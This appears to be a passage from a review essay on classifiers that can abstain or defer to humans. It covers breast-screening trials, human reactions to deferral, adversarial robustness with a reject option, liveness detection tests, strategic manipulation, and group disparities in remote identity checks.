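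Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss gives the optimal rule if the network can represent any function. Real networks are more limited, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes later work showing that the guarantee can then fail. Minimising the loss may not find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even if the network could represent them. Much of the later theory is about finding losses without this weakness.

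Mao also covers systems with several experts, who differ in accuracy and cost, and a two-stage method that trains only the deferral rule and leaves the existing classifier unchanged. The two-stage method would suit a hospital that has bought approved software and cannot retrain it, although the system loses the benefit of specialisation.

Good data on experts' decisions is scarce. Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers because real decisions were difficult to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for chest X-rays. A deferral rule trained on one doctor's decisions may also work poorly for a colleague.

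### Evidence from breast cancer screening

Breast screening is a natural use for deferral because almost all scans are normal. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that over 99% are cancer-free. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan independently. If either suspects cancer, the case is discussed further to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

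The largest study is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction on the remaining 42%. Radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

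After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software's warnings led to the detection of 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the group screened with it.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it mainly for scans it had tagged as normal. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

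Eisemann and colleagues then simulated a programme in which nobody read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer scans. Compared with screening without software, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15.0% lower. Few cancers would have been lost. In the group with software, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and only 20 of them had cancer. The simulation could not include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

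A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a strategy in which the software can also recall women by itself. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the simulation, which used 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht. The team used half of the data to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The software estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. It decided the cases with low uncertainty and passed the other 61.9% to two radiologists.

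The hybrid strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The uncertainty estimate identified scans that the software read less well. Among the confident cases, the software scored a scan with cancer higher than one without 96% of the time, compared with 87% among the uncertain ones. The software alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and Verboom suggested that radiologists could review these too, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their scan.

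Trial results published in 2026 are more mixed. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial of 31,301 women in Spain. Every examination was assessed both by standard double reading and by a strategy in which AI software cleared low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, so it failed the trial's requirement that its recall rate be acceptably close to that of standard reading.

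*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the software's developer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the software strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Those figures imply that the software strategy detected 43 more cancers, but the published detection rates imply a difference of only about 30. The software isn't approved to clear scans without a radiologist.

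At least one radiologist read every scan in Sweden's MASAI trial. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the AI software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, which reduced screen reading by 44%. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to standard double reading. It also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include tumours that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This supports the claim that the software did not make interval cancers much more common, but does not show that it reduced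 them.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the UK GEMINI study, which used the software live only as an extra reader. The extra reader found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%. The 44% reduction in workload shown in the table comes from modelling a workflow in which the software replaced one of two radiologists for some scans.

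| Study | Type of evidence | Radiologists reading each low-risk scan | Cancers detected | Recalls | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Live use | 2 | +17.6% | −2.5% | Not measured |
| PRAIM | Simulation | 0 | +16.7% | −15.0% | −56.7% |
| Utrecht | Simulation | 0 | About the same | About the same | −38% |
| Spain | Both strategies on the same women | 0 in the software strategy | +15.2% | +14.8% | −63.6% |
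| MASAI | Randomised trial | 1 | +20% in early results | 2.0% to 2.2% in early results | −44% |
| GEMINI | Simulation | 1 | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

None of these studies sent a woman home on the software's decision alone. The evidence from live use is strongest for systems in which a person still reads every scan, while the evidence for leaving scans unread comes from simulations and from the Spanish trial's parallel readings.

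Live use can also reveal problems that tests on old data miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software for the UK's National Health Service. On old scans, using it as the second reader cut simulated reading time by 32%. When 12 sites ran it on new cases without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the old scans that the thresholds had to change. With the wrong threshold, a deferring system can send experts more cases than they can handle or keep cases that it should pass on.

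### Harder cases and limited time

An expert's usual error rate is a poor predictor of their error rate on deferred cases, because people and software often struggle with the same inputs. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the software was uncertain about.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured this overlap with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal. The software correctly classified 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Individual volunteers had correctly classified 96% of all pictures, so they seemed well suited to judging the deferred ones.

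The researchers then showed 198 people recruited online 80 deferred pictures, half of which the software had classified correctly. Without seeing the software's answers, people correctly classified 66% of the pictures it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, the latter no better than guessing. In the mix that the software actually deferred, they would have been right about 60% of the time. Deferral would have raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on 1% of the pictures, or about 0.02 points overall.

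Deferral also changes the mix of cases the expert sees. In PRAIM, cancer was detected in 6.2 per 1,000 women overall, but the rate was 14.2 per 1,000 among scans not tagged as normal. If radiologists read only those scans, they would see cancer more than twice as often, which might keep them alert or make them recall more women. The Utrecht strategy would not have had this effect, because the software also kept many of the clear cancers. The scans it deferred had 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 9.8 among those it kept.

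Hard cases also take longer to read. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, removing the scans tagged as normal, which made up 56.7% of the total, would save only about 43% of the reading time. The saving could be larger, since the tag may have led radiologists to read those scans faster.

Experts' time also limits how many cases a system can defer. If a clinic's specialists can read 100 deferred scans a day and a new camera causes the software to defer 120, the backlog will reach 400 patients after 20 working days. The clinic could instead rank each day's scans by *q* − *m*, the gain from deferring, and send only the top 100. Ranking them by the software's uncertainty alone would waste some of the specialists' time on cases they cannot judge any better than the software can.

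Bondi and colleagues set a similar limit, choosing deferral thresholds that maximised accuracy while sending people about 1% of the pictures, or roughly 1,000 a month instead of 109,000.

A larger trial of software in breast screening, called EDITH, has just begun in England and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

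### How experts react to an abstention

Researchers who simulate deferral usually assume that experts judge a deferred case as they would without software. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption by varying what people saw with each picture. The table gives the share of correct answers. The figures in the bottom row are estimated from the published averages.

| | Not told that the software deferred | Told that it deferred |
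|---|---|---|
| Software's answer hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Software's answer shown | About 56% | About 59% |

Knowing that the software had deferred improved people's accuracy, perhaps because they realised that the picture was difficult and looked more carefully. The researchers did not record how long people took, so this explanation remains untested. Seeing the software's answer lowered accuracy overall. When people saw only the answer, a correct one raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the correct answers, so these had less room to raise accuracy. Designers should therefore be cautious about showing the software's best guess when it defers a case.

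*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less helpful reaction among 259 US clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination. Each clinician first judged three patients without software and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the software's predictions. For the other, the software withheld doubtful predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

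These are the results for the conditions on which the software's predictions were doubtful:

| | No software | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without software, and they rated the cases as harder. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box saying they understood that it was not. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. The wildlife study had only one question per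 picture, so an abstention could not point people towards a different answer.

This reaction could reverse the result of a simulation. Clinicians working alone were wrong 38% of the time, and those who saw the deferral message were wrong 45% of the time. If the software would have been wrong on 40% of the deferred decisions, deferral would appear to reduce errors in a simulation that used the 38% figure, but increase them in one that used the 45% figure. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not, so the true size of that difference is uncertain.

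Experience may reduce the problem. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software in their practice, but by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group was smaller and included a higher proportion of physicians, so experience may not fully explain the difference. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would show some of them.

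PRAIM limited the software's influence on suspicious scans by asking for the radiologist's judgement first and displaying a warning only if the two disagreed. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077. It will become clearer whether they were right to reject the rest only after two to three years of follow-up, when some of the women whose scans prompted those warnings may have developed cancer.

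## How attackers exploit a reject option

An ordinary impostor presents their own face or finger and hopes for a match, while a more determined attacker studies the system and prepares an input for it. If the system can abstain, the determined attacker may try to cause a wrong decision that the abstention rule doesn't catch, or to make the system abstain on honest users. Widening the abstention band makes the first attack harder and the second easier.

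### Small changes that cause wrong decisions

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) mentions stickers that can make software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. With a digital image, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's scores, change every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeat.

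If the classifier can abstain, the attacker must obtain a wrong class and also avoid an abstention. Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks with an extra "abstain" output. In one of their attacks on these networks, they searched for changes that maximise

highest score of any wrong class − max(score of the true class, score of "abstain")

Once this is above zero, the network gives a wrong answer. They measure a classifier's performance with two rates:

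- The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on.
- The adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter, within a distance ε, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) combines errors on original and altered inputs into a single robust error. An input counts as an error if the classifier misclassifies or abstains on the original, or if it assigns a wrong class to any altered version within ε of the original. Abstaining on an altered version does not count as an error.

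### What a margin costs

In Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest defence, the classifier abstains near the border between classes, on any input within a distance γ of one that it would put in a different class. In their tests on small colour photographs, distance means the largest change to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8.

Suppose γ is 4. If the classifier is right about a picture 5 from the border, the attacker can move it at most 3 past the border, which is still inside the abstention band. If the picture is 3 from the border, the attacker can move it 5 past and cause a wrong decision, but the classifier would have abstained on that picture without an attack.

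In general, the attacker must cover the distance to the border plus another γ. Let *F*(*d*) be the share of inputs that the classifier would get wrong without abstaining, or get right with a distance of less than *d* to the border. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

natural error = *F*(γ)

adversarial error ≤ *F*(ε − γ)

A larger γ lowers the limit on adversarial error and raises the natural error. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for a network that had already practised on altered pictures during training:

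| γ | Unaltered pictures classified correctly | Abstentions | Wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The widest band cut the adversarial error by more than three quarters, but the classifier then abstained on almost half of the ordinary pictures. More than half of those abstentions replaced correct answers.

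Nobody can calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a large neural network. Laidlaw and Feizi instead attack each incoming image themselves and abstain if a change of size γ or less alters its class. This slows each decision, and a weak attack may miss a nearby boundary.

The networks with an "abstain" output avoid that search. One of them abstained on 46.5% of unaltered pictures and classified 52.8% correctly, with an adversarial error of 12.1%. This result is only slightly better than the widest band's, but the researchers tested the network with six attacks and the band with one, so the band's results may be too favourable. Networks trained against one attack also tended to be weak against another, so tests with only a few attacks may overstate how well a defence works.

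### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr proves that any classifier that can abstain and withstands changes up to ε can be converted into one that always answers and withstands changes up to ε/2, with no increase in robust error. So although it seems easier to notice that someone has altered a picture than to work out what it originally showed, the advantage is limited.

Suppose the abstaining classifier withstands changes of up to 8, and an attacker has changed a picture by up to 4. The new classifier works as follows:

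1. Run the abstaining classifier on the altered picture. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it abstains, search all pictures within 4 of the altered one until it gives a class for one of them, and use that class.
3. If it abstains on all of them, guess.

The altered picture is within 4 of the original, and every picture in the search is within 4 of the altered one, so every picture in the search is within 8 of the original. Within that distance the abstaining classifier is either right or abstains, so any class the search finds must be correct. The search always finds a class, because the original picture is within its range and the abstaining classifier classifies it correctly.

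The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The second step makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² pictures to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A faster search guided by the network's scores might find an answer, but is not guaranteed to.

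The reduction is still a useful check on published claims. For example, a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues implied at least 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 2.9 (by a different measure of distance). By Tramèr's argument, some classifier without abstention should then reach 75% against changes half that size, 1.45, but the best one known when Tramèr wrote reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

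Most of those detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who knew the abstention rule and tried to get around it. Stronger attacks later broke several of them. One detector for handwritten digits was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn many 3s into real 8s, so the claim could not be right.

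Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would be surprising even though it is very slow, because more computing is not known to make classifiers more robust. More training data does seem to, but the conversion needs no extra data. A designer could still object that such a slow classifier is unsurprising, and the question remains open. But results for certified methods, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, fit Tramèr's view. The best certified classifier without abstention reached 39% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4, and one with abstention reached 37% for changes of up to 8.

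Abstention can still double the size of the change that a classifier withstands. Tramèr proves this with a conversion in the opposite direction, which makes the classifier abstain whenever a change of ε/2 would alter the class. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's band with γ = ε/2, and it has the same drawback of abstaining on unaltered inputs near the border.

The proof works only if distance is measured so that two changes of size 4 never combine into a change larger than 8. The usual measure for stickers, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, does not have this property, so the result does not directly apply to the stop sign.

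### Charging for abstentions on altered inputs

Both definitions of robust error treat abstaining on an altered input as free. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a self-driving car which cannot read a slightly altered speed limit sign may need a human to step in. They propose a cost that depends on the size of the change, *r*. One version is

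cost of abstaining = (1 − *r*/ε)ᵗ

The penalty is 1 for an error or for abstaining on an unaltered input. The penalty for abstaining falls as the change to the input grows, and it falls faster with a larger *t*. With ε = 8 and *t* = 1, it is 0.75 after a change of 2 and 0.25 after a change of 6. A simpler version applies the full penalty for abstaining up to some small change and none beyond it. For each input, the attacker picks the wrong decision or abstention with the highest penalty.

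A defence can look much stronger or weaker depending on how abstentions are scored. A method called CCAT abstained on only 1.8% of unaltered handwritten digits, and its robust error was 24.5% when abstentions on altered digits did not count as errors. But changes no larger than a twentieth of the permitted size could make it abstain on 99.3% of the digits. When Chen and colleagues counted abstentions on digits with such small changes as errors, its robust error rose to 99.4%.

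A band of the right width can do well by this measure. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε = 8, every input starts at least 6 from the border on the correct side, and the classifier abstains within 2 of the border. The classifier still decides correctly after any change smaller than 4. After a larger change it may abstain, but it never gives a wrong answer, because the attacker can get no more than 2 past the border. Without the band, any change of more than 6 could cause an error.

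Real pictures often lie closer to the border. Chen and colleagues built a classifier of this kind that abstained on about 5% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures it would have classified correctly. When abstentions counted as errors only for changes up to a tenth of ε, the classifier's loss was 43%, compared with 50% for the best earlier method. When the attacker could make changes of up to 16 instead of 8, the loss rose to 78%, so the attacker still usually succeeded.

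The penalty for rejecting an input falls as the alteration grows because heavily altered inputs are harder to classify, but it is a poor measure of the harm to the user. A driver whose car cannot read a sign has the same problem however much someone altered the sign. A designer worried about disruption should therefore also penalize rejections of heavily altered inputs.

### Masks, photographs and replays

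An attacker may hold up a photograph of someone else's face to the camera, replay a video of it or wear a mask of it. A margin around the decision boundary offers no guarantee against these attacks, because it only covers small changes to an image. Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for signs of such fakes. It is in effect another reject option, because a live user mistaken for a fake gets no identity decision and has to try again or use a fallback.

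*FD-MAD* (2026), a paper on detecting photographs that blend two faces, uses the error rates from the international standard for PAD testing:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the system classifies as attacks.

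These rates trade off like the FMR and FNMR, so testers often report the BPCER at a fixed APCER.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested PAD products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally and published the results in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. The simplest class was printouts and screen replays, the next included masks and cut-out photographs, and the hardest used specialised hardware or other expensive methods.

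The rally covered 12 passive systems, which analyse pictures taken beforehand, and six active ones, which testers assessed through the whole process of capturing a live user's face. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the required BPCER, but only one met the required APCER. Two of the active systems met the required BPCER, and three met the required APCER. Only one system of each type met every requirement.

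| System | Type | Live users turned away (BPCER) | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| Idemia | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds for the whole transaction |
| Identy.io | Active | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iOS | 0% | Under 20 seconds for the whole transaction |

The figures for Identy.io come partly from its own release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Its system stopped every attack but missed the 5% limit on BPCER on iOS. Paravision's system had a lower BPCER, but its results leave out any difficulty users would have had in taking the picture. The times also measure different things, so they do not support Paravision's claim that passive systems are ten times faster.

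Even when a test measures an APCER of 0%, the true rate may still be above zero by the 3/*n* rule. An attacker can also choose the kind of attack that works best against a particular product. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round of tests, one system accepted 88% of screen and printout attacks, while the median system accepted 2%.

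Earlier active systems had much higher error rates for live users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives BPCERs of 3.5% to 58.6% in that round, so none met the benchmark of 3%. The rally's limit was 5%, so the numbers of systems that passed in each are not directly comparable. In the earlier round, a failure to respond counted as an error for a live user but not for an attack, so a system could reach an APCER of 0% by never responding. Tramèr's robust error has the same asymmetry.

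A product that works well in an office may turn away many more people at home. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers. In office light, with staff guiding the capture, seven kept the BPCER below 3% on all three phones. Four did so when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did so in near darkness. One system turned away nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in near darkness. The study included no attacks, so nobody can tell from it whether a vendor could relax the check in poor light without letting in more masks.

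Since attacks are usually rare, most people PAD turns away are honest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transactions are attacks. A system with Idemia's error rates would stop about 97 of them and turn away about 4,800 live users. With Paravision's rates, it would stop 98 and turn away about 500. The fallback must handle everyone turned away, including any attackers who continue.

### Forcing abstentions

An attack on availability stops legitimate users from using a system. If the system has a reject option, an attacker can do this by making the classifier abstain often, without breaking in or switching the system off. The attacker could smear a fingerprint scanner, shine a lamp into a gate's camera or flood an online service with ambiguous images.

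Distance to the decision boundary shows why forcing an abstention is easier than causing an error. For example, an input may lie 6 units from the boundary, on the correct side, while the width of the abstention band varies.

| γ | Change needed to force an abstention | Change needed to force a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only by reaching the border at 6 | More than 6 |
| 2 | 4 | More than 8 |
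| 4 | 2 | More than 10 |

Widening the reject band increases how far an attacker must shift an input to cause a wrong decision, but it reduces the shift needed to cause an abstention by the same amount. A designer who widens the band to improve security should therefore check that the fallback can handle more cases.

Suppose an online service's classifier receives 10,000 applications a day and sends 500 to human reviewers, who can handle 600. An attacker submits another 1,000 applications a day, with pictures chosen to make the classifier abstain. The reviewers now receive 1,500 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 900 a day. If they pick at random from each day's cases, they reach only about 200 of that day's 500 honest applicants. The attacker has increased total traffic by only 10%, which may not look alarming.

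The reviewers could keep up by spending 40% of the usual time on each case, but they would probably make more mistakes. The service could also set a default for cases that nobody reviews in time. An attacker who creates a backlog can then get in if the default is to accept, or shut out honest applicants if the default is to deny.

An attacker may also force an abstention on their own case to reach a weaker fallback. Suppose a face check accepts 0.01% of impostors and abstains on 1%, and the fallback wrongly accepts 2% of the impostors it sees. The overall chance of acceptance is

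0.01% + 1% × 2% = 0.03%

If impostors can make the face check abstain every time, perhaps by covering part of the face, their chance of being accepted rises to 2%, which is 67 times as high as before. As with age checks, the operator should then strengthen the fallback.

Some simple countermeasures are to monitor the abstention rate for each camera and each source of applications, reserve some reviewers for established customers, and make bulk submissions expensive. Attempt limits help against floods from one source, but they can also let an attacker lock someone out by failing repeatedly in that person's name. These measures do not help if the system's owner abuses abstention to keep certain people out.

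### Applicants who adapt to the rule

Some people manipulate a system without a technical attack, as when a job applicant exaggerates on a CV to pass an automatic filter. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study whether abstention discourages this. In their model, the designer announces the rule first, and applicants then decide whether to inflate their scores.

True scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and applicants with scores above 0 are qualified. The classifier predicts "qualified" for scores of 0 or more, but it abstains on any score closer to 0 than a threshold *T*. An applicant gets a utility of 1 from acceptance and 0 from an abstention or denial. Inflating a score by a distance *d* reduces that utility by *d*²/*K*², so nobody inflates a score by more than *K*, and a larger *K* makes manipulation easier.

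Suppose *K* is 1. Without abstention, everyone with a true score between −1 and 0 raises it to 0, and the classifier wrongly accepts a quarter of all applicants. If the designer sets *T* to 1, an applicant needs a score of 1 to be accepted. Reaching the threshold is no longer worthwhile for unqualified applicants, so they stop trying, and the classifier abstains on those with scores between −1 and 0.

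The next table shows the best rule when the designer's loss is 1 for each error and 0.3 for each abstention. The distance moved is the total inflation by unqualified applicants divided by the number of all applicants.

| *K* | Designer's loss without abstention | Designer's loss with abstention | Distance moved without abstention | Distance moved with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0 |
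| 3 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 |

Abstention discourages unqualified applicants from inflating their scores when manipulation is hard enough to limit what they can do. If it is so hard that almost nobody tries, there is little manipulation to discourage. When *K* is 3, abstention halves the number of unqualified applicants who inflate their scores, but those who do must inflate them further, so total manipulation rises. When *K* is above 4, everyone can reach any threshold, and abstention does not reduce the designer's loss.

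A designer who chooses the best *T* is never worse off for having the reject option, because setting *T* to 0 removes it. Choosing the best *T* requires a good estimate of how difficult manipulation is.

Abstention can make qualified applicants worse off. When *K* and *T* are both 1, the half of them with true scores between 0 and 1 also have to inflate their scores to avoid an abstention, though they could have been honest if the classifier never abstained. On average, inflating their scores takes away a third of what acceptance is worth to them.

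The model also fixes the classifier's threshold at 0, which makes abstention look more important than it is. If the designer could accept scores of 1 or more and deny the rest, unqualified applicants would be deterred just as well when *K* is 1. All the qualified applicants would inflate their scores enough to pass, so there would be no errors and no abstentions. The higher score needed for acceptance is the deterrent, and abstention's advantage over a higher threshold is that a qualified applicant who refuses to exaggerate may get a second check instead of a denial.

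A second check also gives unqualified applicants an incentive to seek an abstention, which the model leaves out. With *K* and *T* both at 1, someone with a true score of −1.5 could raise it to just above −1 and receive an abstention instead of a denial. This costs about a quarter of the value of acceptance, so it is worthwhile if the second check wrongly accepts more than about one in four such applicants.

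## Who is refused most often, and what it costs them

Coverage and selective risk are averages, so a system can score well on both and still serve one group badly. That group may get more abstentions, more wrong decisions or both, and its members may also find the fallback hardest to use.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Suppose a classifier is applied to 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. It can either classify all of them or abstain when its confidence is low.

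| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if it always decides | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Abstentions | 150 (16.7%) | 40 (40%) | 190 (19%) |
| Errors among the remaining decisions | 15 of 750 (2%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 30 of 810 (3.7%) |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate by more than two-thirds and helps both groups, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 23 percentage points. The classifier is also more than twice as likely to abstain on a member of group B as on a member of group A. 82% of group A receive a correct automatic decision, compared with 45% of group B.

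*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each one, a network can learn a shortcut. The chest X-ray task, for example, was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom are still undiagnosed. Abstention does little for these patients if the network labels them healthy with high confidence.

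Jones and colleagues tested a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they lowered its average coverage from 100% to 50%, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

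To explain the difference, Jones and colleagues use a quantity called the margin. It equals the classifier's confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when the answer is wrong, on a scale where a pure guess between two classes has a confidence of 0. If the abstention threshold is τ, then

accuracy on decided cases = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if the classifier was right about at least half of the group to begin with, and lowers it otherwise. The next table applies the formula to four invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with τ = 1.

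| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no abstentions | Accuracy with abstentions | Share abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 64.8% | 67% |
| 4 | −0.3 | 38.2% | 28.6% | 66% |

Abstention narrows the accuracy gap between groups 1 and 2 from 13.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because both groups approach 100%. The gap between groups 2 and 3 widens from 26.2 to 30.8 points. Abstention is therefore most likely to narrow a gap when the classifier already works well for both groups. Even then, the result depends on the measure, since the ratio of group 2's error rate to group 1's rises from 7 to about 27 with abstention.

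Jones and colleagues also compared their classifiers with a benchmark that has the same total numbers of right and wrong decisions but distributes them among the groups at random. The classifiers did worse than the benchmark for the worst-served group. To match it, a group with three times the error rate of the others would need at least three times their share of cases that are close to a guess, since the classifier abstains on those first. A group for which the classifier makes confident mistakes will rarely meet this condition.

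### Five remote identity checks

The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested whether commercial products for checking identity online work equally well for different groups. GSA runs Login.gov, a service with more than 100 million users for signing in to government websites. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 3,991 people whom GSA recruited between August 2023 and April 2024.

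Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and repeated this for five code-named products in random order. The false negative rate is the share of genuine users whom a product turned away for any reason, including a blurred picture, an unreadable document, a failed check for a live face or a false non-match. The rate therefore combines abstentions with denials.

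| Product | False negative rate | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower rate) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points | Black or African American, and darker skin tones (higher rates) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points | None reported |

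For every million genuine applicants, Marmot would turn away about 105,000 and Hedgehog 531,000. The choice of product therefore matters more to most users than any difference between groups within a product.

Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if every group's rate falls within a set margin around the overall rate. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* singles out Marmot and Badger for both low error rates and similar results across groups. But the margin is so wide that Badger could turn away 7% of one group and 22% of another and still count as equitable.

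The margins are wide partly because some groups were small. To calculate each margin, the researchers redrew the sample 1,000 times and recorded the largest chance deviation in any group's rate. A small group's rate varies most from one draw to the next, so it can widen the margin for every group. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 participants, and its rates for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger were close to the upper limit, so a larger study might have found a difference in those products too.

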